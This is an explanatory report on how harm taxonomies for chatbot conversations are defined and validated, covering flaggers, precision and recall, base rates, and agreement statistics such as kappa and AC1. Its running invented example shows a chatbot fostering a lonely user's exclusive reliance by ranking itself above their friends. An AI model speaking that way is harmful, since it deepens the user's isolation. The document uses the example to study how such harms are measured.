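# Validating Taxonomies of Conversational AI Harms Used by Automated Flaggers

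## Harm taxonomies and the flaggers that apply them

A harm taxonomy is a list of categories of harmful or risky content or behaviour, with a definition for each. Companies that run chatbots use these lists to decide which replies to block and which conversations staff should review. Researchers use them to estimate how often chatbots do things such as encourage self-harm or foster dependence. Chatbots produce far more text than people could read, so a program called a flagger does most of the sorting. It marks text as falling under a category, and is now usually a language model.

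In an invented exchange, a user who has just quarreled with a friend writes to a chatbot, "You're the only one who understands me." The chatbot replies, "I am. Other people don't listen to you the way I do." Someone who cared about the user might worry about this exchange, even though it contains no threat, crime or insult.

Whether a flagger catches the exchange depends first on its list of harm categories. Llama Guard, a family of flaggers from Meta, uses fourteen, including violent crimes, hate and indiscriminate weapons. The closest match is suicide and self-harm, which covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse acts of intentional self-harm". The chatbot's reply does none of these, so Llama Guard would not flag the exchange. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) reproduces Llama Guard's definition along with those of sixteen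 other taxonomies and benchmarks.

Flaggers can reach different results without making a mistake, because they apply different lists of harms. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines eight risky chatbot behaviours for a monitoring system built at Microsoft. One of them, human-replacement encouragement, covers replies that present the model as "superior to or a substitute for human relationships", so a reply in which the chatbot ranks itself above other people as a listener is flagged. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a category that can apply to the user's message too, called exclusivity claims, for users who treat a chatbot as uniquely understanding compared with the people in their lives.

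### Two families of list

Content hazard lists name things a text may contain or help someone do, such as crime, hate, weapons, sexual content and self-harm. They come from social media moderation, and Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, trace the history from early toxic-comment classifiers to the language models that now screen chatbot traffic. Examples include the lists used by Llama Guard, the AILuminate benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, OpenAI's moderation model, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Google's ShieldGemma, which have between four and fourteen categories each. Stepanov and Smechov's own flagger, also called Opir, has 996 labels on three levels, including some for harmless text that touches on a sensitive subject. The definitions in these lists mostly describe the text itself. In a sample that also included several child-safety lists, Egal and Taskin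 found 144 categories with definitions clear enough to code. Of these, 104 describe the model's output, 25 describe the user's intent, and 15 describe the user's condition or the effect on the user.

Lists of psychological or relational harm cover what happens between a user and a chatbot, such as attachment, dependence, isolation and manipulation. Many come from research on companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use as a friend or partner. Nguyen and colleagues list 14 behaviours by which users show emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 harms that may follow. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) has five categories, including emotional over-attachment and the reinforcement of social isolation. These lists overlap with the first family. The flagger prompt used in *AICompanionBench* (Ren,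 Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) includes control and manipulation alongside physical aggression and substance abuse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of 35,390 Replika excerpts with a similar mixture, from relational transgression to misinformation. Some schemes also record the chatbot's part in the harm. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme in which the chatbot can be a perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler. In the invented exchange the chatbot is an enabler, since the user brought up the idea and the chatbot backed it.

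### From a category to a flag

A flagger needs more than a category name and a one-line definition. Coders, the people who assign categories to text, need a codebook, which gives full instructions with inclusions, exclusions and examples. Akpinar and colleagues' entry for human-replacement encouragement includes replies in which the chatbot claims to be better company for the user than friends or family. It excludes neutral remarks that a chatbot can complement other support, or that some users may prefer an AI in particular circumstances. Under these rules, a flagger should flag "Other people don't listen to you the way I do" but not "I'm glad it helps to talk to me."

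Developers can give the codebook to the flagger in one of two ways. The more direct way is to put it in a prompt. Nguyen and colleagues use a template with slots for the definition, the contrast with neighbouring categories and the decision rules. The message to classify follows, marked as the target, with up to five messages on either side for context. A language model then answers yes or no. To change the definition, the developer edits the prompt.

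The longer route turns the codebook into training data. Akpinar and colleagues fed each definition to software that split it into 20 subtypes and wrote 700 single-message probes and 300 longer scenarios meant to elicit the behaviour. Chatbots responded to these, and a language model judged each reply three times against each of the eight definitions, with the majority judgment becoming the label. This produced 47,062 replies and about 374,000 labels, 2.7% of them positive. They then trained a small statistical classifier on this data to recognise each behaviour without the codebook.

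A trained classifier usually gives a text a score, and a threshold determines whether that score leads to a flag. In a sample output that OpenAI publishes for its guardrail software, a text scores 0.95 for hate and 0.12 for violence, and only hate is flagged. Operators can often change the threshold. Mozilla.ai's page *openai moderation* documents a wrapper that rejects a text if OpenAI has flagged it or if its highest category score exceeds a limit the operator sets. A lower limit catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Akpinar and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold, choosing the highest value that still caught at least 90% of the positives in a human-labelled development set. A language model then checked the replies the classifier had picked out, and a reply was flagged only if the model agreed.

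The operator decides what to do with a flag. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests filtering the content, sending the request for review or acting against the account that submitted it. Akpinar and colleagues want counts instead, and they warn against using a flag to judge any particular user. They ran their two-stage system on 6,237 chatbot replies from a collection of conversations with delusion-linked behaviour and found at least one risk factor in 14.9% of the replies. In the invented exchange, a block would keep the reply from ever appearing, a review would show the person's private remark to a stranger, and a count would only add one to a total.

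### Four levels of measurement and three kinds of error

When a flag looks wrong, the fault may lie at any point on this path. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) offer a way to locate it in *Position*. They argue that measuring the behaviour of AI systems is like measuring ideology or democracy in the social sciences, where nobody can observe the thing directly and people dispute what it means. They separate four levels, adapting a 2001 framework by the political scientists Adcock and Collier.

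| Level | What it is | In the invented exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The broad range of meanings people attach to an idea | A chatbot coming between a person and their friends |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | The reply presents the model as superior to, or a substitute for, human relationships |
| Instrument | The procedures and tools that produce the labels | Coder guidelines, flagger prompt, classifier, threshold |
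| Measurement | The result | A flag on this reply, or a flag rate over thousands |

Systematization narrows the background concept to a definition, and operationalization turns that definition into working tools. Wallach and colleagues want people to debate the two separately, because they can debate the definition without engineering knowledge. A psychologist or a user of companion apps, for example, can say whether it captures what matters.

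Bad categories arise during systematization. Suppose a company lists "claims of understanding" as a harm and defines it as any reply in which the chatbot claims to understand the user. A flagger could apply this clear definition without error, but it would flag both the invented reply and "I understand, let's try another formula" in a conversation about spreadsheets. The category doesn't separate replies that worry people from replies that don't. A list with no category for the exchange containing the invented reply also fails at systematization.

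If a category's definition is vague, systematization has stopped too early. When the definition says only "fosters unhealthy dependence", one coder may mark the reply because it sets the chatbot above the user's friends, while another leaves it unmarked because they think a single sentence cannot foster dependence, and both have followed the instructions. Wallach and colleagues describe the same problem in two stereotyping benchmarks, whose hired annotators had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is.

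Misapplying a good definition is a fault of the flagger. Even given the Microsoft definition with all its exclusions, a flagger might pass the reply as ordinary reassurance. Ben-Zion and colleagues gave several language models the same relational categories, in the same wording, as instructions. Llama Guard 4 detected none of the inappropriate replies, while other models caught more than half.

A wrong flag can come from a badly defined category or from a flagger that misapplies a sound one, and retraining the flagger won't fix a bad category. The two errors can be hard to tell apart because both produce the same wrong flag. When Akpinar and colleagues ran a language model over Replika conversations, it flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. Of the flagged replies, 77.1% contained actions set between asterisks, the usual way of narrating role-play, compared with 25.1% of the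 rest. Akpinar and colleagues leave open whether the model found real claims of embodiment or took fiction literally. Their published definition exempts descriptions of hardware and tool use but doesn't mention role-play, so the definition may be as much at fault as the model.

The choice of flagger can change results substantially even when the text stays the same. On the 6,237 replies mentioned above, Akpinar and colleagues' small classifier working alone flagged 37.8%, while the two-stage system flagged 14.9%, though both used the same eight definitions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found a wider gap in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They ran the automated scorers from five safety benchmarks, all with harm categories drawn from the usage policies of major AI providers, on the same stored replies. On one set of prompts, one scorer called 97.4% of the replies unsafe and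 another about 12%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell correctly treat this as an effect of the scoring protocol, but it is also partly a disagreement about definitions, since the first scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe while the second requires specific harmful details. When a definition isn't written down separately from the scorer, it is difficult to tell whether a fault lies in the definition or in how the scorer applies it.

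### Reference labels, precision, recall and base rate

Researchers check a flagger by comparing its output with reference labels, which people have given to the same text, often by majority vote. These labels may come from only a few people. Nguyen and colleagues had three to five coders label each transcript, whereas Akpinar and colleagues relied on a single annotator. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) checks two flaggers against 100 hand-labelled pairs of messages.

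Precision and recall summarise how well a flagger's output matches the reference labels. Precision is the share of units flagged for a category that have that category's reference label. Recall is the share of units with that reference label that the flagger caught. A flagger can therefore score high on both even if the reference labels are wrong.

Ben-Zion and colleagues put 100 synthetic prompts to five chatbots, and a senior author with experience as a psychotherapist judged 64 of the replies inappropriate and 433 appropriate. Their flagger caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate replies and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate ones.

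- Precision = correct flags / all flags = 38 / (38 + 22) = 63%
- Recall = correct flags / all inappropriate replies = 38 / 64 = 59%

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all units that belong to the category. In this test it was 13% (64 of 497), because many of the prompts were included to provoke bad replies. Base rates in ordinary traffic are much lower. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of self-harm in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, at about 5 in 10,000 queries, and that of hate or toxicity at about 14 in 10,000. Exclusivity claims like the one in the invented exchange are also rare. Even among users of companion apps, Nguyen and colleagues found only 16 in 12,726 user messages, roughly one in 800.

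If a flagger with the recall and false-alarm rate of Ben-Zion and colleagues' system had to find something that rare in 100,000 messages, it would catch 75 of about 126 genuine cases. It would also wrongly flag 5.1% of the other 99,874, or some 5,070 messages. Precision would fall from 63% to about 1.5% solely because genuine cases are rarer. Nguyen and colleagues tested their own flaggers on sets with one positive for every four negatives, and they warn that the precision they report does not carry over to natural conversation.

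### Why agreement is not enough

Reliability means that a text gets the same label whoever applies the codebook and whenever they do it. Validity means that the labels pick out what the taxonomy's makers intended. Low reliability limits validity. If every reply either belongs to a category or does not, then one coder is wrong whenever two disagree. Two coders who disagree on 30% of replies therefore have an average error rate of at least 15%, whatever the correct labels are. A flagger trained on such labels learns their errors too, and testing it against them cannot show whether it has got the category right.

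High agreement, however, does not guarantee that coders are right. Two coders who never disagree may both be wrong every time. If a category covered replies that contain the word "listen", coders would agree perfectly, and kappa, a common measure of agreement corrected for chance, would be at its maximum. A one-line program could apply the category with 100% precision and recall. But it would flag advice on where to listen to a podcast along with the invented reply, and it would not flag "You don't need anyone but me."

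Nobody would publish that category, but real lists have a milder version of the same problem. Wallach and colleagues argue that checking instruments against labelled data covers only one, very narrow kind of validity. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. Their two-stage system reached an average precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76 across the eight behaviours, which they present as evidence that a fixed set of definitions can be measured, not that the set captures psychological risk. They chose the behaviours partly because annotators could label them reliably from a single reply. That rule is sensible for building a flagger, but it excludes any harm that only becomes visible over months of conversation, however serious.

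## Agreement between human coders

A flagger can only match human labels consistently if the humans agree on them. Researchers test this by giving the same texts to two or more coders, who apply the codebook without consulting each other. With two coders, the simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of texts that both labeled the same way.

Percent agreement can be high even if nobody reads the texts. Two coders who each flag a random 2% of conversations will agree on about 96% of them, nearly always because both left the conversation unflagged. Chance-corrected coefficients discount the agreement that the coders' labelling rates alone would produce. Most of them take this form:

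coefficient = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how E is calculated.

### What each coefficient treats as chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares two coders. It treats chance as two people labelling blindly, each at their own usual rate. If one coder flags a share p of the texts and the other a share q, then:

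E = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

With more than two labels, E is the sum, over all the labels, of one coder's rate multiplied by the other's.

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, allows more than two coders. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of coders who agree about a text, averaged over all texts. If four out of five coders flag a conversation, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so that conversation scores 0.6. To calculate chance agreement, E, Fleiss pooled all the labels and assumed that every coder guesses at the pooled rates, which makes E the sum of the squared rates. Every text must have the same number of labels, but different people can label different texts.

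Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, counts disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how much pairs of labels would differ if they were drawn at random from all the labels in the study. Alpha works with any number of coders, even if some of them skipped texts. It also lets the researcher decide how far apart two labels are. Duran, Battle and Smith (2022), in *Inter-annotator Agreement Using the Conversation Analysis Modelling Schema, for Dialogue*, give an example from labelling speech, where confusing two kinds of question is a smaller error than confusing a request with an acceptance.

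Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008, assumes that coders guess only on hard texts. For a yes-or-no label with an average flag rate of p, Gwet estimates the share of guesses as 4p(1 − p). This equals 1 when coders flag half the texts and approaches 0 when they flag almost none. Two random guesses match half the time, so:

E = 2p(1 − p)

With K labels, E is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the labels, divided by K − 1.

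The design of a study narrows the choice of agreement statistic. Fleiss' kappa suits a study in which the same number of coders label each text. Alpha is better when that number varies, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' study. If a text can belong to several categories at once, it is clearest to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question and report agreement for each. Alpha can also produce one overall figure, using a distance based on how many categories two coders' sets share, but this figure can hide a category that coders cannot apply reliably if they can apply ten others.

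Plain kappa ignores the order of severity levels, so it counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close. With linear weights on a five-point scale, neighbouring levels get 0.75 and opposite ends get 0. Alpha can do much the same by using distances between levels. However, the weights can hide the disagreement that matters most for flagging. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) scores the replies of chatbots acting as counsellors from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm), and counts 2 or above as harmful. Linear weights penalise a disagreement between 1 and 2 only lightly, but it decides whether the reply counts as harmful. Researchers who use a severity scale should therefore also report agreement on the yes-or-no decision.

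### A rare harm, worked through

Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 conversations, looking for replies like the one in the invented exchange. Each coder flags 20 conversations, and they have 10 in common.

| | Coder 2 flags | Coder 2 does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Coder 1 does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- Percent agreement = (10 + 970) / 1,000 = 0.98
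- Cohen's kappa: E = 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, so kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49
- AC1: E = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, so AC1 = (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.98
- Agreement on positives = 2 × 10 / (20 + 20) = 50%

Fleiss' kappa and alpha also come to 0.49.

The figures differ because of the 970 conversations that neither coder flagged. Percent agreement counts them all as full agreement. Kappa gives them very little weight, since two people who rarely flag anything would agree on most of them by chance. AC1 assumes that a coder who leaves a question about spreadsheets unflagged is not guessing, so it subtracts hardly any chance agreement. That assumption is reasonable for the spreadsheet question, but it makes AC1 almost insensitive to whether the coders flag the same conversations. If they had flagged 20 conversations each with none in common, AC1 would still be 0.96, while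 kappa would drop just below 0.

Agreement on positives excludes the 970 shared negatives. Removing 900 of them from the sample would lower percent agreement to 0.80, AC1 to 0.71 and kappa to 0.38, but agreement on positives would stay at 50%. Kappa rises towards agreement on positives as the number of shared negatives grows, which is why the two are so close in this example.

Agreement on positives is the most useful of these figures for evaluating a flagger. If we treated coder 1's labels as the reference and coder 2's as a flagger's output, precision and recall would both be 50%. So when a developer tests a flagger against one of these coders, a second trained person would score no higher than 50% on the same test.

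Agreement on positives does not correct for chance. The correction is barely needed here, because two coders flagging at random at these rates would both flag the same conversation only 0.4 times on average, giving 2% agreement on positives. A common label would need the correction, because coders who each flag 80% of texts at random reach 80% agreement on positives. Researchers should therefore calculate this type of agreement for whichever label is rare. Better still, they can publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate all the other agreement figures.

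### The same effect in published studies

In MHSafeEval, simulated clients try to draw chatbot counsellors into seven kinds of harm, including gaslighting and inducing dependency, and a language model judges the outcome. To check the judge, Lee and colleagues had two experts independently mark 100 dialogues as harmful or not. The judge agreed with one of them on 86.8% of the dialogues, yet kappa was only 0.327. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the expected agreement:

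E = (0.868 − 0.327) / (1 − 0.327) = 0.80

The agreement expected by chance was high because nearly all the dialogues were harmful, making "not harmful" the scarce label here. The published precision and recall fit a table in which the judge and the expert both labelled 75 dialogues harmful and 4 not harmful, while the judge alone labelled 5 harmful and the expert alone labelled 7 harmful. Agreement was therefore 93% on the "harmful" label and 40% on the "not harmful" label. The judge's percent agreement with the second expert, who labelled more dialogues not harmful, was lower (80.0%), but kappa was higher (0.387).

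These figures compare a model with a person. The same results imply that the two experts agreed with each other on between 72% and 81% of the dialogues both had ruled on, so the judge agreed with one expert more often than the other expert did. All of these agreement rates may be too high, because Lee and colleagues excluded the dialogues on which an expert gave a neutral verdict, nine for one expert and ten for the other, and those were probably the hardest to judge.

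Two other studies report enough to make the same calculation. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic language models on harmful prompts. Two experts marked 1,440 replies as safe or unsafe and recorded the variety of Arabic. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots word their refusals, and two coders labelled the features of 77 refusals.

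| Decision | Percent agreement | Kappa | Implied E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply safe or unsafe (Abdelnasser and colleagues) | 85.8% | 0.714 | 0.50 |
| Dialogue harmful or not, model against expert (MHSafeEval) | 86.8% | 0.327 | 0.80 |
| Variety of Arabic (Abdelnasser and colleagues) | 98.1% | 0.419 | 0.97 |
| Refusal explicit or not (Li and colleagues) | 97.4% | 0.820 | 0.86 |
| Refusal offers an alternative or not (Li and colleagues) | 96.1% | 0.916 | 0.54 |

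The top two rows have almost the same percent agreement, but one kappa is more than twice the other. Abdelnasser and colleagues chose their replies so that about half had a flag from at least one automated classifier, which kept the labels fairly balanced. In the refusal study, the coders disagreed three times about an alternative offer and twice about explicitness, but kappa is higher for the alternative offer because its labels were more evenly split.

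The Arabic labels most resemble labels for a rare harm, because only 22 replies ended up with a label other than Modern Standard Arabic. The experts disagreed on 27 replies, which is more than that. Kappa partly reflects this disagreement at 0.419, while AC1 is 0.981.

### Clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies

The same arithmetic limits what readers can conclude from a widely seen figure in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The document describes guides, which the company calls taxonomies, for three areas. The first covers psychosis, mania and less severe signs such as isolated delusions. The second covers suicide and self-harm, including indirect signs of risk. The third, on emotional reliance, distinguishes healthy use from patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Each guide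 describes the conversations it applies to and the desired and undesired model responses.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles the invented exchange. A user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people, and the model answers that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from GPT-5 and earlier models in difficult conversations and judged each one desirable or undesirable. Their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability.

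The post gives no kappa, and readers cannot work one out, because it does not give the share of replies that the clinicians marked as undesirable. It says only that this share was 39% to 52% lower for the new model than for GPT-4o. Two assumptions about the balance of labels show how much depends on it:

- If each clinician marked half the replies undesirable, E = 0.50, and kappa lies between 0.42 and 0.54.
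- If each put 80% of the replies on one side, E = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa lies between 0.09 and 0.28.

The 71% to 77% agreement could reflect moderate agreement beyond chance or almost none. It would be unfair to assume almost none, since OpenAI picked difficult conversations on which clinicians might well differ, but the percentages don't show that agreement was moderate either.

The clinicians also judged replies, so their agreement does not show whether they would classify the same conversations as emotional reliance. OpenAI's estimates of how common these conversations are depend on that classification. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, percent agreement would be uninformative, because two coders who each flagged 3 messages in 10,000, with none in common, would still agree on 99.94% of all messages.

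### Cut-offs and their origins

Researchers often judge an agreement coefficient against a standard scale, most commonly the one Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. It labels kappa values as follows: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example in their paper, in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. They set no minimum for acceptable agreement, but *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) cites them when describing 0.6 to 0.8 as the usual threshold for sufficient agreement in language research.

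Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. He advised researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.800. The rule goes back to a 1969 study of television violence that he worked on. He said the choice of standard should depend on the consequences of a wrong conclusion, but people often omit this qualification when they quote the numbers.

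The main problem with any fixed cut-off for kappa is that the same coders, using the same codebook, can pass or fail depending on the sample. Suppose two coders each catch 90% of the true cases of a harm and wrongly flag 5% of everything else, making their errors independently. On a sample where half the texts are true cases, their kappa is 0.72, or "substantial". On a sample of ordinary conversations where 2% are true cases, it is 0.23, barely "fair", even though percent agreement rises from 86% to 90%. Agreement on positives also falls, from 86% to 28%, because most flags in the second sample are false alarms. A kappa from a sample that researchers have enriched with suspected positives does not show how well the same coders would agree on ordinary conversations.

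Kappa also depends on the number of labels. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts review 500 prompts. The experts agreed on whether a prompt was harmful in 94.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.820. They agreed less often on the final label, in 91.0% of cases, but kappa was higher, at 0.888, because there were twelve possible labels and chance matches were less likely. The team warns against comparing the two kappas directly, and using a single cut-off for both would encourage that comparison.

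Cut-offs also don't reflect how serious a mistake would be. A research team counting how often chatbots claim to have feelings may be able to accept a kappa of 0.6. A company that locks accounts based on a flag should want much better agreement on the positives, however the scale labels its kappa.

### Uncertainty and unused labels

An agreement coefficient calculated from a sample is an estimate, and for a rare harm it can be imprecise even when the sample is large. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.30 to 0.68, or from fair to substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. The interval is this wide because only 30 of the 1,000 conversations were flagged by either coder.

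Researchers often calculate such intervals by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled texts, with repeats allowed, recalculate the coefficient, and do this thousands of times. Abdelnasser and colleagues did so for their 1,440 replies. The interval for the safety labels was narrow, from 0.677 to 0.750. The interval for the variety of Arabic, which the same experts labelled in the same replies, was much wider, from 0.231 to 0.590.

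A rule of thumb for sample size from one task can mislead in another. *Common Law Annotations* estimated from a pilot that five-point ratings of ordinary chatbot replies would have a margin of about 0.1 either way with 50 items and 0.05 with 400. If a harm occurs in 2% of conversations, 400 of them would contain only about eight cases. Precision for a rare category depends on how many positives the coders see, so a study of one needs either a very large sample or an enriched one whose make-up the researchers report.

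In the extreme case, neither coder ever uses a label. Li and colleagues' codebook includes hedging, where a chatbot softens a refusal with words such as "I don't think I can". Neither coder found a hedge in any of the 77 refusals. Observed and expected agreement were both 1, so the formula for kappa divides zero by zero, and Li and colleagues correctly report it as undefined. AC1 would be a perfect 1 for the same data, but the coders have shown only that they can both leave the label unused. If one coder had flagged a single hedge and the other none, kappa would have been 0. Neither result would be much evidence about the quality of the definition, so a team that wants to test it needs to find some hedged refusals first.

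### Whether agreement vouches for the codebook

Coders may agree for reasons that have little to do with the codebook's text, so a high kappa doesn't establish that the codebook is reliable, even with a narrow confidence interval and many positive cases.

Coders who agree may share conventions that nobody wrote down. For example, Akpinar and colleagues' definition of claims to a physical body excludes role-play, and two coders applying it might decide informally that actions between asterisks are role-play. They would then agree on all replies containing such actions, but a new coder with the same codebook could reasonably flag every one of them.

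The 2023 *Common Law Annotations* experiment measured agreement between researchers rating qualities of ordinary chatbot replies rather than harms. Six pairs started from the same one-sentence definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The members of each pair rated replies separately, then met to discuss their differences and write guidelines. Two pairs re-rated the same 50 replies after each discussion until their average kappa reached 0.7, then repeated the process with new replies. The other four pairs moved on to new replies after each discussion, and none reached 0.7.

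Coders in the two successful pairs agreed less across pairs than within them, because each pair had settled the hard cases differently. When coding information content, one pair considered how specific a reply was, while the other considered its length and correctness. Lee and colleagues compare this to common law, in which each country's courts build up their own precedents.

They then gave the written guidelines to crowd workers selected for agreeing well with the researchers on a trial task. Kappa between workers using the same guidelines ranged from 0.09 to 0.58, depending on the guidelines and the quality rated. The guidelines that produced the best overall agreement, with kappas of 0.46, 0.54 and 0.56, came from a pair that had never reached 0.7 themselves. Guidelines from one of the successful pairs produced kappas of 0.37, 0.09 and 0.19. Some of the disagreement may reflect careless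 work, since crowd workers have less reason to be careful than researchers do. But carelessness can't easily explain the ranking of the guidelines, which suggests that a pair can raise its own agreement without making its instructions clearer to others.

Coders who wrote the codebook have an even greater advantage. The two coders in Li and colleagues' refusal study are among the study's authors, and the annotators had revised the scheme over three rounds of practice coding and discussion. They then agreed perfectly on whether each chatbot had complied and, if not, what reason it gave. This shows that the distinctions are clear to people who helped draw them, but not that someone new to the codebook would reach the same labels by following its fairly intricate rules, such as choosing the reason closest to the words of refusal.

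A third way to get high agreement is to ask an easier question. In SalamahBench, the experts only confirmed or rejected a category already proposed for each prompt. They gave the same answer for 94.2% of the 291 prompts in this comparison, with a kappa of 0.839. They worked without seeing each other's answers, but both saw the same proposed category.

Experts may accept a suggested category as close enough even if they would never have thought of it themselves. For instance, the team had mapped a source category called "Mental Health Or Overreliance Crisis" to suicide and self-harm. An expert might confirm that label for a prompt about relying too heavily on a chatbot, yet choose a different one from a full list. Rejections can also hide disagreement, because every rejected prompt went into "Other". Two experts who both rejected a label therefore count as agreeing, even if they had different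 categories in mind.

Abdelnasser and colleagues acknowledge that the experts confirmed categories rather than choosing them. Still, partly because of these results, they gave each of the remaining 10,254 prompts to just one expert. If the 9% disagreement rate on final labels also applied to these prompts, a second expert would have labelled about 920 of them differently.

A stronger test gives the codebook to new coders who did not help write it and who get no more coaching from its authors than any later user would. If a category calls for clinical judgement, the coders should be clinicians who did not sit in on the discussions of the codebook. The authors fix the text beforehand and choose conversations that they did not use to develop it, with enough positive examples of each category. The coders pick from the whole list, including "none of these", and the authors report the counts for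 each category separately. Duran and colleagues took a similar approach when they gave their dialogue scheme to novices to see whether they would come to understand the labels in the same way.

The new coders' labels can be compared with each other and with the authors' labels. If the new coders disagree with each other, the definition is probably too vague, although some disputes come from differences in values that no rewording will settle. If they agree with each other but not with the authors, the codebook conveys a clear meaning that the authors did not intend, which comparing only the authors' labels would not have revealed. This second result matters a great deal for automated flagging because a language model prompted with the codebook, like the new coders, has the written definitions but not the conversations in which the authors settled the hard cases.

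## Disputes over category boundaries

Coders who label the same text differently may disagree about whether it is harmful at all. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, quote a chatbot telling a user, "I'm proud to have walked this with you." They code such messages as platonic affinity and recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express platonic or romantic interest in users, but another coder might see the same messages as warm and harmless.

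Coders may agree that a text is harmful but disagree about its category. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had four people judge a request for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs. Two marked it as harassment, and the other two did not, probably because they considered it hate speech.

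Coders may also understand a rule in the same way but disagree about whether it is right. Some people consider a request for help pirating a film to be a request for help with a crime, while others think piracy is too minor to count. With a clearer definition, coders would all know which label to give, but they could still disagree about which label the request deserves.

### Reading a table of confusions

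Kappa does not distinguish disputes about whether a message is harmful from disputes about which of two neighbouring categories it belongs in. A confusion table, which sets one coder's labels against the other's, can separate them. For example, if two coders sort 200 messages from an enriched sample into hate, harassment or neither, the table shows how many messages only one coder placed in a harm category, and how many one coder labelled hate and the other harassment.

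| | Coder 2: hate | Coder 2: harassment | Coder 2: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: hate | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Coder 1: harassment | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| Coder 1: neither | 5 | 5 | 90 |

The coders agree on 150 of 200 messages, and kappa is 0.60. Of their 50 disagreements, 30 are between hate and harassment and 20 involve "neither". They mostly agree about what is harmful, so the codebook needs a better rule for telling hate from harassment, or it should let coders apply both labels.

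Another pair of coders could use each label as often as the pair above and reach the same kappa of 0.60, with only 10 of their 50 disagreements between hate and harassment. The other 40 would be about whether a message is harmful, and a rule for separating hate from harassment would not resolve them.

Published studies show disagreement both between neighbouring categories and over the line between harmful and harmless. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which is about an AI assistant's contributions rather than harms, two people sorted 120 items into five types or "none". Their most common confusion, on 13 items, was between providing data and synthesising or reframing. Kappa was only 0.23 even without the items marked "none", so most of the disagreement was between the types. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares a language model's labels with human ones on 7,838 texts. The model labelled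 748 texts as hate that people had labelled non-hate, and did the reverse for 270. This scheme has no neighbouring categories, and the imbalance suggests that the model set a lower threshold for harm than the people did.

A confusion table cannot distinguish a dispute over values from a vague definition. Disagreement about piracy would appear under "neither" whether coders held different values or the definition of crime was vague. Researchers can tell which is the cause by asking coders whether the written rule covers a contested text and, separately, whether it should. The wording needs work if coders disagree on the first question, but if they disagree only on the second, they are divided over values.

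### Merging and splitting categories

Merging two categories can raise kappa if coders often confuse them. In the table above, combining hate and harassment turns 30 disagreements into agreements and raises kappa from 0.60 to 0.80. For the other pair of coders, the same merger leaves kappa at 0.60 because few of their disagreements were between those categories. Merging the wrong categories can lower kappa. If the coders in the table only had to decide whether a message was hate, with harassment merged into "neither", their kappa would fall to 0.47.

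Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that this holds for almost any agreement table with three or more categories: merging some pair raises kappa, and merging some other pair lowers it. With A and E again standing for observed and chance agreement, a merger raises kappa when:

observed confusion of the pair / confusion of the pair expected by chance > (1 − A) / (1 − E)

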